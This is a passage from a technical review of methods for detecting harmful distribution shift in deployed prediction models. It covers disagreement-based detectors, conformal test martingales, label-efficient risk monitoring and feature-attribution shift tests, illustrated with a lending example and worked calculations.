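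In a less artificial test, researchers used US census data from 2014 to train a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied each model to the other states and to later years. About 2 per cent of the detector's alarms were false, but it missed 52 per cent of the harmful shifts. A lender could therefore take an alarm seriously, but could not assume that its model was still performing well without one.

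Another way to find likely failures is to compare models that fit the reference data about equally well. Such models have to make similar predictions where there are plenty of reference cases, but they can differ elsewhere. If the lender has seen few applicants with short histories and high incomes, one model may extrapolate from the histories and another from the incomes. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is a warning. All these models are trained on the reference data, unlike the pair in a retrained-model comparison.

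Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* with a detector called D3M. They train a neural network with a probability distribution over its last layer's weights, so they can draw many variants without retraining. For each batch of new cases, they measure how often each variant disagrees with the main prediction and keep the highest rate. They do the same for many batches of reference data. D3M raises an alarm if the new rate is above, say, 90 per cent of the reference rates.

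This sets the false-alarm rate at about 10 per cent when nothing has shifted. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. D3M needs labels only for the original training. Variants drawn only from the last layer mostly agree, so the researchers add randomness by drawing each variant's predicted class from its probabilities. The disagreement rate therefore partly measures low confidence.

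The table shows the share of harmful shifts that four methods detected from batches of 50 cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement detector that needs the training data and further training during use.

| Method | Heart disease (tabular) | CIFAR-10.1 (photographs) | Camelyon17 (tissue images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on predictions | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
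| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Disagreement was far better than the other methods on the subtle shift in CIFAR-10.1. On the only tabular dataset here, the two-sample test on the inputs did best, and D3M's rate varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.33). All three shifts were harmful, so the table doesn't show whether a method avoids raising alarms when a shift is harmless. To test this, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and applied it to records from later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the methods they compared it with.

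### Monitoring with labels as they arrive

Once outcomes become available, a monitor can test the relation between features and labels directly, but it is difficult to test continually without accumulating false alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a conformal test martingale, which works like a gambler betting that the data have changed.

Each new labelled case gets a score for how strange it is, such as the gap between the prediction and the outcome. Its p-value is the share of scores, among earlier cases and the new one, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A gambler who bets on small p-values multiplies her wealth by 1.5 − p after each case, which is 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise her wealth more than 100-fold.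 If the data are unchanged, she gains nothing on average, and the probability that her wealth ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. Setting the alarm at c = 100 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 per cent.

An ordinary martingale of this kind also responds to harmless changes in the inputs. Prinster and colleagues therefore weight earlier cases by the same density ratio as in importance weighting, which they estimate as data arrive. The guarantee then covers false alarms when P(Y|X) is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct. An alarm can mean that either condition has failed. (The original theorem was wrong because it omitted a condition, "bag sufficiency", under which a new case may depend on the past cases but not on their order. The later version adds it, and the test for covariate shift satisfies it.)

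A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, helps with diagnosis. If only the weighted martingale raises an alarm, Prinster and colleagues infer a concept shift. If both do, they infer a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. This rule would mislead a lender in a recession, when the applicants and their risk change together and both martingales raise alarms. An excess of large p-values can also raise the alarm, so a concept shift that made predictions more accurate could trigger it.

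In a test on medical spending data, the inputs changed after 500 cases without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. For harmful concept shifts on three tabular datasets, the weighted version needed on average 116 to 190 labelled cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks errors directly. Waiting for the labels adds further delay.

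Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, need true labels for only some cases. Their method, which dates from February 2026, lets an auxiliary model guess the missing labels and uses the true ones to correct the result:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, by guessed labels + (error by true labels − error by guessed labels) on labelled cases

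Suppose the lender's model has an error of 8 per cent on 1,500 unlabelled applicants, measured against the guessed labels. On 100 labelled applicants, its error is 9 per cent against guessed labels and 12 per cent against true ones. The corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11 per cent. A bad auxiliary model makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it. Zhang and colleagues can therefore limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm without assuming anything about the type of shift or the quality of the guesses. The labelled cases must, however, be a random sample of current data.

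In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. In an image task, the true average error crossed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled cases did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When they monitored a language model that answers questions, the error crossed the permitted level at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. The method was thus modestly faster than using labelled cases alone, with a permitted false-alarm probability of up to 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not test tabular data.

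Part of the delay arises because the test, like the method of Amoukou and colleagues, uses the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error hides a recent rise. If the error is 5 per cent for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 15 per cent, the average takes more than 250 further steps to exceed 7 per cent, even with perfect measurement.

The lender's more basic problem is that its labels are not a random sample. It could solve this by granting loans to a small random share of all applicants, at some cost. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) offers a statistical alternative, which estimates a model's error in a new setting before deployment and corrects for both the non-random labels and covariate shift. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true error better than corrections for either problem alone. The method assumes that past decisions depended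 only on recorded features, so it wouldn't help if loan officers had relied on impressions they never recorded.

### Harmful and benign shifts in tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models pose a new difficulty for disagreement detectors because training many variants of such a model would be too expensive. A developer trains the model once on millions of synthetic tables. A user then supplies a table of labelled cases and new rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a detector called CALD for two of these models, TabPFN and TabICL.

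CALD sets aside some labelled reference cases, the anchor, and records the model's predictions for a batch of new cases. It then briefly adjusts the last part of the model to predict the anchor labels correctly and to contradict the recorded predictions on the new cases. If the new cases resemble the anchor, these aims conflict, and the loss on the anchor stays high. If they are very different, the model can do both, and the loss falls. CALD repeats this with 50 batches of reference data and raises an alarm if the anchor loss for the new batch is lower than for 95 per cent of them.

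With these settings, the probability of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most about 7 per cent. This guarantee does not cover the main results, because Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues chose the learning rates using data they knew to be shifted. A fixed learning rate performed similarly on average. Their proof that the loss falls under a shift applies only to extreme shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

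They tested CALD on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. The figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far sample averages are likely to stray from the true ones. With 1,280 samples and a 5 per cent error level, it gives

√(ln 20 / 1,280) ≈ 0.048

The threshold is the smallest loss that can be reliably distinguished from chance, but a lender might tolerate only a much smaller loss. With ten times as many samples, the threshold would be 1.5 points.

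The table gives the percentage of batches that set off an alarm on the seven datasets that were originally tabular. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares a case's distance from the known classes with its distance from the data as a whole, both measured in the model's internal representation.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy, points | MMD | Test on predictions | Relative Mahalanobis | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
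|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 100 | 60 | 41 | 92 | 100 |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100 | 24 | 8 | 100 | 24 |
| Folktables income | −3.1 | 100 | 29 | 28 | 2 | 58 |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 100 | 81 | 47 | 71 | 71 |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

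MMD raised an alarm every time, whether accuracy collapsed, as on Covertype, or improved by 9.4 points, as on Adult Income. It correctly detected that the inputs had changed, but that does not show whether the change was harmful. CALD raised no alarm on Adult Income, although it performed badly on some of the other benign shifts.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best balance between catching harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones. This is convincing for the seven datasets of images and text converted into features, on each of which CALD with TabICL decided correctly at least 87 per cent of the time. On the seven tabular datasets, CALD averaged 54 per cent correct decisions with TabPFN and 56 per cent with TabICL, hardly better than the 53 per cent for a simple test on predictions. Relative Mahalanobis distance reached 63 per cent, though it missed more than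 half of the harmful batches in the heart disease data.

Such detectors cannot be perfect because, if the correct label for each input stays the same, accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the region where the model is wrong. A shift elsewhere can be large and leave accuracy unchanged, as when the lender replaces one easily predicted group of applicants with another. In an artificial example, CALD rarely raised alarms at a small harmless movement of the inputs but did at larger ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues suggest adding a signal that estimates how many cases have moved into the region where the model is wrong, but the lender would still have to know where that region is.

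## What can changes in feature attributions show?

If the average predicted risk rises, the predictions alone do not show which features raised it. Feature attributions divide each prediction among the features. A team can use one frozen model to compute attributions for the reference data and the new data, then compare the two sets. The comparison again involves one column of numbers per feature, but the numbers are now in the units of the model's prediction, so features that hardly influence the model have little effect on the comparison.

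### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Most methods of this kind use Shapley values. Let v(T) be the model's average prediction when the features in a set T have the applicant's own values and all other features take values from background data, a sample that represents typical applicants. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

S_j = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

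The sum runs over all sets T of features that do not contain j, and |T| is the number of features in T. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in T come before j. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction from revealing feature j after those in T.

A model that uses only the length of credit history might predict a default risk of 15 per cent for short histories and 5 per cent for long ones. If a fifth of the background applicants have short histories, the average prediction is 7 per cent. A short history therefore gets an attribution of +8 percentage points and a long one −2.

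An applicant's Shapley values add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average background prediction, a property called efficiency. When the student campaign raises the share of short histories to 60 per cent, the mean attribution rises from 0 to 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4 points. The average prediction rises by the same amount, from 7 to 11 per cent.

This calculation keeps the original background. If the lender replaced it with the new applicants, the average background prediction would be 11 per cent, a short history would get +4 and a long one −6, and the mean attribution would be zero again. Each applicant's explanation would change even though the applicant and the model had not. A comparison that holds the model fixed must therefore hold the background fixed too.

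The team also has to decide how to fill in the hidden features. The interventional method draws their values without regard to the revealed ones, so a feature that never changes the prediction always gets zero credit. The observational method draws only values that are plausible given the revealed ones. If the model uses income but not occupation, occupation can still get credit under this method because it is correlated with income.

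Attributions are more informative when the model combines features. Suppose f = x₁·x₂, and the background features are independent with mean zero. The average prediction is 0 when both features are hidden. It is still 0 when only x₁ is revealed, because x₂ averages zero. Each feature thus contributes nothing if it comes first and the whole product if it comes second:

S₁ = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (x₁x₂ − 0) = x₁x₂/2

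S₂ is the same. Because S₁ depends on both features, a test on S₁ can detect a change in how x₁ and x₂ are related, which a test on x₁ alone cannot.

Attributions offer no such gain for a linear model. With interventional values, the attribution of feature j is a_j(x_j − μ_j), where a_j is its coefficient and μ_j its background mean. This only moves and rescales the feature, so the KS distance is the same for the attribution as for the feature, or zero if the coefficient is zero. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a new correlation between two features changes the attributions of a linear model. They change because the example fills in the hidden features using the correlation in the new data, so the explanation method changes along with the data.

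### Comparing the order of importance

A simple way to monitor attributions is to rank the features by their average importance and check whether the order changes. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial service that does this with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking:

NDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

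Here a(f) is a feature's importance in the training data, fᵢ is the feature in place i of the training ranking, and f′ᵢ is the one in place i of the new ranking. The value is 1 if the two rankings have the same order, and the service raises an alert if it drops below 0.9.

Suppose debts, income and age have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If debts and income swap places in the ranking, NDCG is 0.715/0.789 = 0.91, so the service raises no alert even though the most important feature has changed. If debts fall to last place, NDCG is 0.86 and the service raises an alert.

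NDCG uses only the order of the new attributions, not their size. In the student campaign, the average absolute attribution for credit history rises from 3.2 to 5.6 points. If debts and income stay at 6 and 3 points, credit history still ranks second and NDCG stays at 1. Mougan and colleagues demonstrate the same weakness on artificial data. When they raised both features by the same amount, the distributions of the attributions changed but their order did not.

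Nigenda and colleagues suggest that a change in attributions can warn early, and without labels, that a model has lost accuracy. Their case study tests the service's bias monitoring instead, so it does not support this claim.

### A classifier test on attributions

Mougan and colleagues compare whole distributions of attributions instead. Their Explanation Shift Detector is a classifier two-sample test, like the one for input data, and works as follows:

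1. Train the model and freeze it.
2. Compute attributions for reference cases that were not in the training data, because the model may have overfitted the training cases.
3. Compute attributions for the new cases in the same way.
4. Train a second classifier, the detector, on half of the pooled attributions to tell new cases from reference cases, and measure its AUC on the other half.

In the student campaign example, the AUC would be 0.70, the same as for the length of credit history itself, because the model gives each length a single attribution.

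The detector is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each attribution by a coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients show which features are involved. A large positive coefficient for debts means that the more debts add to an applicant's predicted risk, the more likely the applicant is to come from the new data, other attributions being equal. A team can use other classifiers, but then needs another way to find out which attributions matter.

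Chance alone can push the AUC slightly above 0.5, and attributions can shift when the distribution of predictions does not. It is therefore too simple to expect a change in the model's predictions if the AUC is above 0.5, as the documentation for skshift, the software package for this method, advises. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and the two features then swap ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution, but the attributions for x₁ rise by 1 on average and those for x₂ fall by 1, so a detector could separate the samples perfectly. A KS test on either input would also find this shift, and the model remains accurate if the outcome still follows the same sum.

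Conversely, predictions can change while the distribution of each attribution stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives an example for comparing social groups that applies equally to reference and new data. Let f = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the reference data the two features always differ, and in the new data they are always equal. Each attribution has the same distribution in both samples, but the predictions change from +1 or −1 to 0. Testing the attributions one at a time would miss this. A logistic regression on both attributions would also miss it, because no straight line separates the two samples. A KS test on the predictions would find a distance of 0.5. Although attributions add up to the prediction, a particular test on them may still miss a change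 in predictions.

### Does the detector find more than simpler tests?

In their first experiment, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 reference cases with two independent, normally distributed features, x₁ and x₂, and 50,000 new cases in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. The outcome was x₁·x₂ plus a little noise, and the model used gradient-boosted trees, adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. KS tests gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 for the two inputs, and 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ for their attributions.

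Single-feature tests cannot detect a change in correlation, so the contrast is not very impressive. If the model has learned the product, each attribution is half the prediction, and a test on the prediction would detect the same change. The experiment did not include such a test, but its result is easy to estimate. A correlation of 0.2 lowers the share of negative products from 50 to 43.6 per cent, which gives a KS distance of about 0.064. With 50,000 cases in each sample, the p-value would be about 10⁻⁸⁹. With 500 in each, the critical distance is 0.086, so the lender could easily miss the same shift, whether it tested predictions or attributions.

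The second experiment is a better test. Mougan and colleagues added a third, independent feature, so that the outcome was x₁·x₂ + x₃, and raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂ step by step from 0 to 1. They scored each method by the Pearson correlation between its output and the size of the shift. A score of 1 means that the output rose linearly with the size of the shift.

They also tested the same score on US census data. They trained a model to predict income using data on White people only, then applied it to data with a growing share of people from another racial group. Race was not one of the model's features. The table shows both experiments. Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the values in one sample must move to match the other.

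| Method | Growing correlation, boosted trees | Unseen group, logistic regression | Unseen group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance, predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Order of importance (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Estimated model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
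| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The detector ranked first in the correlation experiment. Attributions should help there because the attribution for x₃ is x₃ itself, so the change in the product affects only the other two attributions, while the prediction combines all three. A correlation of 0.2 raises the mean of the product by 0.2 standard deviations but the mean prediction by only 0.14, because x₃ adds variation of its own. Detecting the smaller shift equally reliably takes about twice as many cases, and with nine unaffected features like x₃ it would take about ten times as many.

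Attributions would help even more if two changes cancelled out in the prediction. Suppose f = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄, and both pairs of features develop a correlation of 0.2. The mean prediction does not change and the standard deviation of the predictions grows by only 2 per cent, but the average attributions for x₁ and x₂ rise and those for x₃ and x₄ fall.

But the measured lead over predictions is small, at 0.99 against 0.97 and 0.96. The score also measures how steadily a test's output rises, rather than how early or reliably it detects a shift. A test that jumped to its maximum at the first sign of a shift would be an excellent alarm but would score poorly. The comparison omits the rates of missed shifts and false alarms, which a lender would need to know.

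The lead over the classifier on inputs is much larger, at 0.99 against 0.18, but it probably depends on which classifier Mougan and colleagues used, which they do not name. They write that this comparison follows work by Barrabés and colleagues, whose classifier is based on trees, and elsewhere they list a classifier on inputs as able to detect this kind of shift. But an earlier version of the paper, *Explanation Shift* by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), restricts the detector to linear models and presents the classifier on inputs as a variant of it, so the classifier behind the 0.18 was probably linear too.

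Logistic regression on the inputs cannot detect a change that affects only a correlation, as in the simulations by Hinder and colleagues. It succeeds on attributions because those of the lender's model include the product term x₁x₂/2, whose mean rises from 0 to 0.5 as the correlation grows from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that attributions can make a shift detectable by a simple classifier, but not that they contain anything a more flexible classifier couldn't find in the inputs, from which the attributions are computed.

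A clearer advantage is that the detector can show which features are involved. At a correlation of 1, Mougan and colleagues found that it correctly gave x₁ and x₂ non-zero coefficients and x₃ a coefficient near zero. A test on the predictions has only one number per case, so it cannot separate the features.

For the unseen group, the plain KS test on inputs did as well as the detector (0.99 against 0.98), and Mougan and colleagues call the difference insignificant. This is expected when the individual features shift. For the logistic regression model, attributions measured in log-odds are rescaled inputs, so the detector has little room to improve on the input test.

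### What attributions add about the model

Tests on inputs give the same result whichever model the lender uses, but attributions depend on the model. When Mougan and colleagues varied the model but not the shift, decision trees only one or two levels deep showed almost no explanation shift, while more complex models showed more. A small tree may never use the features that changed.

The AUC also depends on the detector. In one comparison on the unseen group, with boosted trees as the model, a logistic regression detector had an AUC of 0.605 and a single decision tree had 0.546. A low AUC can therefore mean that the detector is weak. In further tests, the AUC rose with the detector's complexity and then levelled off, but it levelled off later for a boosted-tree model than for a linear one.

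Mougan and colleagues also tested a more realistic shift. They trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied it to 2018 data from California, five other states and Puerto Rico. They ran the detector separately for each place and compared its AUC with its AUC on held-out Californian data from 2014, which is a better baseline than a fixed 0.5. The AUC was closest to this baseline for California in 2018 and furthest for Puerto Rico.

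To find the features responsible, they drew 1,000 random subsamples of the Californian data and 1,000 from each of the other places, and compared the resulting detector coefficients by Wasserstein distance. For Puerto Rico, the largest differences were in place of birth (0.81) and occupation (0.31). For California in 2018, all differences were below 0.1.

The results changed with the prediction task, even for the same places and years. For a model that predicted employment, citizenship was the main feature for Puerto Rico. For a model that predicted long commutes, the detector found the largest shift in Kansas. A test on the inputs shows that Kansas differs from California, but can't show that the difference matters more to the commuting model than to the income model. The commuting result may not be stable, because in 2023 Mougan and colleagues named Puerto Rico as the most different place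 for the same task.

The detector can work with other kinds of attribution. LIME, a method that approximates the model near each case with a simpler one, detected shifts about as well as Shapley values but was much slower, and its results can depend on how the team defines "near". Mougan and colleagues compared interventional and observational Shapley values on four census tasks and found practically identical AUCs, for example 0.736 for both on income. Both the model and the detector were linear in that test, so the result may not apply to models that combine features. All these experiments used tabular data, and Mougan and colleagues leave open whether the method is useful for images or text.

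The tests on other states don't show whether the shift was harmful, because the detector uses no labels. A large explanation shift may leave accuracy intact, as when x₁ and x₂ swap ranges, and attributions can also stay stable while accuracy falls. If interest rates rise and the same applicants become riskier, the frozen model still gives them the same predictions with the same attributions. In the first version of *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) presented the method as a better indicator of falling performance than tests on inputs or predictions. In 2025, Mougan and colleagues stated that the method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of performance.

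Feature attributions can reflect a concept shift if the team has labels to train a second model and compares its attributions with those of the first. In one example, one model learned x₁²·x₂ and the other learned x₁·x₂² on the same inputs. The attributions differed, although the distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions did not differ detectably.

### Attributing the model's errors

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) also uses labels, but without training a second model. It applies Shapley values to the model's loss instead of its prediction. v(T) becomes the average loss, given the case's true outcome, when the features in T have their actual values and the others come from the background. A feature's attribution is negative if the feature reduced the error on that case and positive if it increased it.

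Take the model that predicts a risk of 15 per cent for short histories and 5 per cent for long ones, and let the loss be the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. For an applicant with a short history who defaults, the loss is 0.85² = 0.7225. With background values for credit history it would average 0.8665, so the attribution is −0.144. If the applicant repays, the attribution is +0.016. When 15 per cent of applicants with short histories default, as the model predicts, the average is

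0.15 × (−0.144) + 0.85 × 0.016 = −0.008

so credit history helps the model with these applicants. If their default rate falls to 5 per cent, the average becomes +0.008, and credit history makes the model worse. Throughout this change, the attribution of the prediction for a short history stays at +8 points.

Lundberg and colleagues tried this on hospital records of 147,000 procedures. They trained a model on the first year to predict how long a procedure would take and treated the next three years as deployment. Labels arrive quickly in this setting because the hospital knows the duration as soon as the patient leaves the room. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the loss attribution for room 6 changed clearly at that point.

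They also found two problems that nobody had noticed. A spike in the loss attribution for general anaesthesia came from a temporary fault in how the hospital had configured its electronic records. Atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, was a useful feature at first, but it gradually became less useful and eventually increased the model's error. New technology and staffing changes had changed how long it took to perform ablation, a treatment for the disorder. The researchers could identify the feature from the attribution, but they had to look into the procedures to find the cause.

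If nothing had changed, testing the loss attributions of all 2,185 features at the 5 per cent level would produce about 109 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by lowering the p-value limit to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The trend for atrial fibrillation was far below that limit, with a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, but a weaker trend in a rarely used feature could easily go unnoticed.

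## What does it mean when the layers disagree?

A lender that monitors inputs, attributions and predictions will sometimes get an alarm from only one of them. An applicant's features determine the attributions, and the attributions add up to the prediction. These relationships limit which combinations of alarms are possible and what the lender can conclude from them.

### The order of the layers

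Suppose the lender freezes both the model f and the explanation method, including its background data. An applicant's attributions then depend only on the applicant's features. By the efficiency property, they also determine the prediction, so the lender could delete the features after computing the attributions and still recover every prediction. If the distribution of the features stays the same, then so do the distributions of the attributions and the predictions. Turned around, this means that

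prediction shift ⇒ explanation shift ⇒ input shift

Mougan and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for individual cases, that two applicants with different predictions must have different attributions. But applicants with different features can have the same attributions, and different attributions can add up to the same prediction, so a shift can disappear between the data and the attributions or between the attributions and the predictions.

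The order holds only if the explanation method is fixed and the attributions add up to the prediction. If the lender recomputed the background from the new data, an equal rise in every applicant's debts would change a linear model's predictions but not its attributions. A lender that stores only the three largest attributions per applicant cannot recover the predictions from those attributions and may miss a shift in the predictions. Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation because a list of changes that would reverse a refusal does not determine the applicant's estimated risk.

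### Four shifts in one small model

Consider a model that predicts how many payments an applicant will miss, f = x₁ + x₂. Here x₁ is 1 if the applicant has moved house in the past year, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant has another loan. A further feature, x₃, is 1 for applications made on a phone, and the model does not use it. In the reference data the features are independent, and 20 per cent of applicants have moved, 60 per cent have another loan and 50 per cent apply on a phone. The probabilities of the predictions are

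- 0 missed payments: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- 1 missed payment: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56
- 2 missed payments: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The attributions are S₁ = x₁ − 0.2, S₂ = x₂ − 0.6 and S₃ = 0.

If phone applications rise to 80 per cent and nothing else changes, a test on the inputs will detect the shift, given enough applicants. The attribution for x₃ stays at zero, and the distribution of predictions does not change.

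Suppose that the other two frequencies swap, so that 60 per cent of applicants have moved and 20 per cent have another loan. The three possible predictions still have probabilities of 0.32, 0.56 and 0.12, so the model predicts the same number of missed payments overall. But the mean of S₁ rises from 0 to +0.4 and the mean of S₂ falls from 0 to −0.4, because moving now contributes more to the predictions and having another loan contributes less.

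Features can also become dependent while their frequencies stay the same. Suppose every recent mover now has another loan, although movers still make up 20 per cent of applicants and people with another loan 60 per cent. The predictions 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Testing each input separately does not detect this change, and neither does testing each attribution separately, because S₁ and S₂ are each a feature minus a constant.

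Finally, suppose interest rates rise and having another loan now leads to two missed payments instead of one, while the pool of applicants stays the same. The model's prediction is now one payment too low for 60 per cent of applicants, but the inputs, attributions and predictions have the same distributions as before.

The table gives the size of each shift as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each value's old and new probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no value in common. "One at a time" means the largest distance for any single feature.

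| Shift | Inputs, one at a time | Inputs together | Attributions, one at a time | Attributions together | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More phone applications | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequencies swap | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Every mover has another loan | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Only the outcomes change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the lender compares all inputs together and all attributions together, the distance never grows from inputs to attributions to predictions. With one-feature tests this order breaks down. When every mover has another loan, the predictions shift although no single input or attribution does. (In a model that multiplies features, single attributions can shift too.)

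An alarm from the predictions alone can therefore be real. If it is, and nobody has updated the model, the inputs must have changed too, so the lender should check for an update and look for a changed relation between features. The reverse pattern can be just as misleading, because a test may miss a shift when it has too little data. In this case, the KS distance between the old and new predictions is 0.08, below the 0.086 needed for significance with 500 applicants in each sample, so the lender could easily miss the shift in the predictions as well.

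### When only the inputs change

An input shift can be harmless when the attributions and predictions stay the same. In an experiment by Mougan and colleagues, the outcome was x₁·x₂ plus noise, and they raised an irrelevant third feature by 1 in all the new data. The inputs shifted, but the attributions, the predictions and the model's performance stayed the same.

Performance stayed the same because the outcome did not depend on the third feature either. But a model can also ignore a feature that affects the outcome. For example, if the lender's model ignores the length of credit history, the student campaign can lower its accuracy without changing its predictions or attributions. If only the inputs have changed, the lender can conclude only that the model's output has the same distribution as before.

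A monitor that uses labels can give better grounds for ignoring a shift. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated a feature and an outcome with a correlation of 0.5. A conformal test martingale, the betting method used in *WATCH*, scored each case by how probable its outcome was given the feature. After 10,000 cases, the mean of the feature jumped from 0 to 20 and the mean of the outcome from 0 to 10, far enough to separate the old and new cases completely. The martingale raised no alarm in the next 10,000 cases, because the expected outcome in the old data rises by half a unit for each unit of the feature, and the new means fit that relation exactly. The prediction intervals remained valid and did not widen. When both means rose by only 2, the outcome rose twice as much as the old relation predicted, and the martingale grew to more than 10²⁵⁵ times its starting value.

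### What attributions can add

No computation on data can increase the information they contain, a standard result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Any information that attributions contain about a shift is therefore already in the inputs. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, derives an exact limit of this kind for monitors of a model that ranks stocks, and the argument applies to any fixed model.

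Suppose the lender has to guess whether a batch of applicants comes from the reference distribution or the new one. Any rule amounts to choosing a set A of possible batches for which the answer is "new". Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reference and new batches that it classifies correctly, is

½ [P_new(A) + 1 − P_reference(A)] = ½ [1 + P_new(A) − P_reference(A)]

The largest possible difference between the two probabilities is the total variation distance d between the distributions of batches, so the best rule has a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + d). The lender can compute the attributions from the inputs, so every rule based on attributions is also a rule based on inputs, and the best rule for attributions cannot beat the best rule for inputs. For a single applicant after the frequencies have swapped, the best guess is right 70 per cent of the time with either features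 or attributions, and 50 per cent with the prediction alone.

This limit applies to the best possible rule, which nobody knows in practice. A real test has only a limited sample, and attributions can help it detect a shift. *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* (2015) notes that two samples become harder to tell apart as they gain dimensions in which they do not differ. If a model uses only five of 50 features, the other 45 always have an interventional attribution of zero, and the lender can drop them. With 500 applicants in each sample and a Bonferroni correction, the critical KS distance is 0.123 for 50 tests but only 0.103 for five. A distance of 0.11 would therefore be significant when testing the five attributions but not when testing all 50 inputs.

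The lender could get this benefit with less computation by testing only the five inputs that the model uses. Attributions also give less weight to features with little influence and, as in the detector of Mougan and colleagues, can turn an interaction into a change in averages. *Failing Loudly* (2018) used a related filter, running two-sample tests on a neural network's outputs instead of on the original data.

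Every filter also discards something. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, splits a shift into the part that is visible in a fixed score and the part that is hidden among cases with the same score. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Computed from the new distribution to the reference one, it gives the average evidence, in bits, that each new case adds in favour of the new distribution. For the shift in which every mover has another loan, with the prediction as the score, the split is

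0.171 bits in total = 0.082 visible + 0.089 hidden

The part of the shift that the predictions don't show is among applicants with a predicted value of 1. In the reference data, 14 per cent of them are movers without another loan, and in the new data none are. The best test on predictions would therefore need about twice as many applicants as the best test on features, even though both are equally good at classifying a single applicant. When the frequencies swap, the predictions show none of the 1.03-bit shift.

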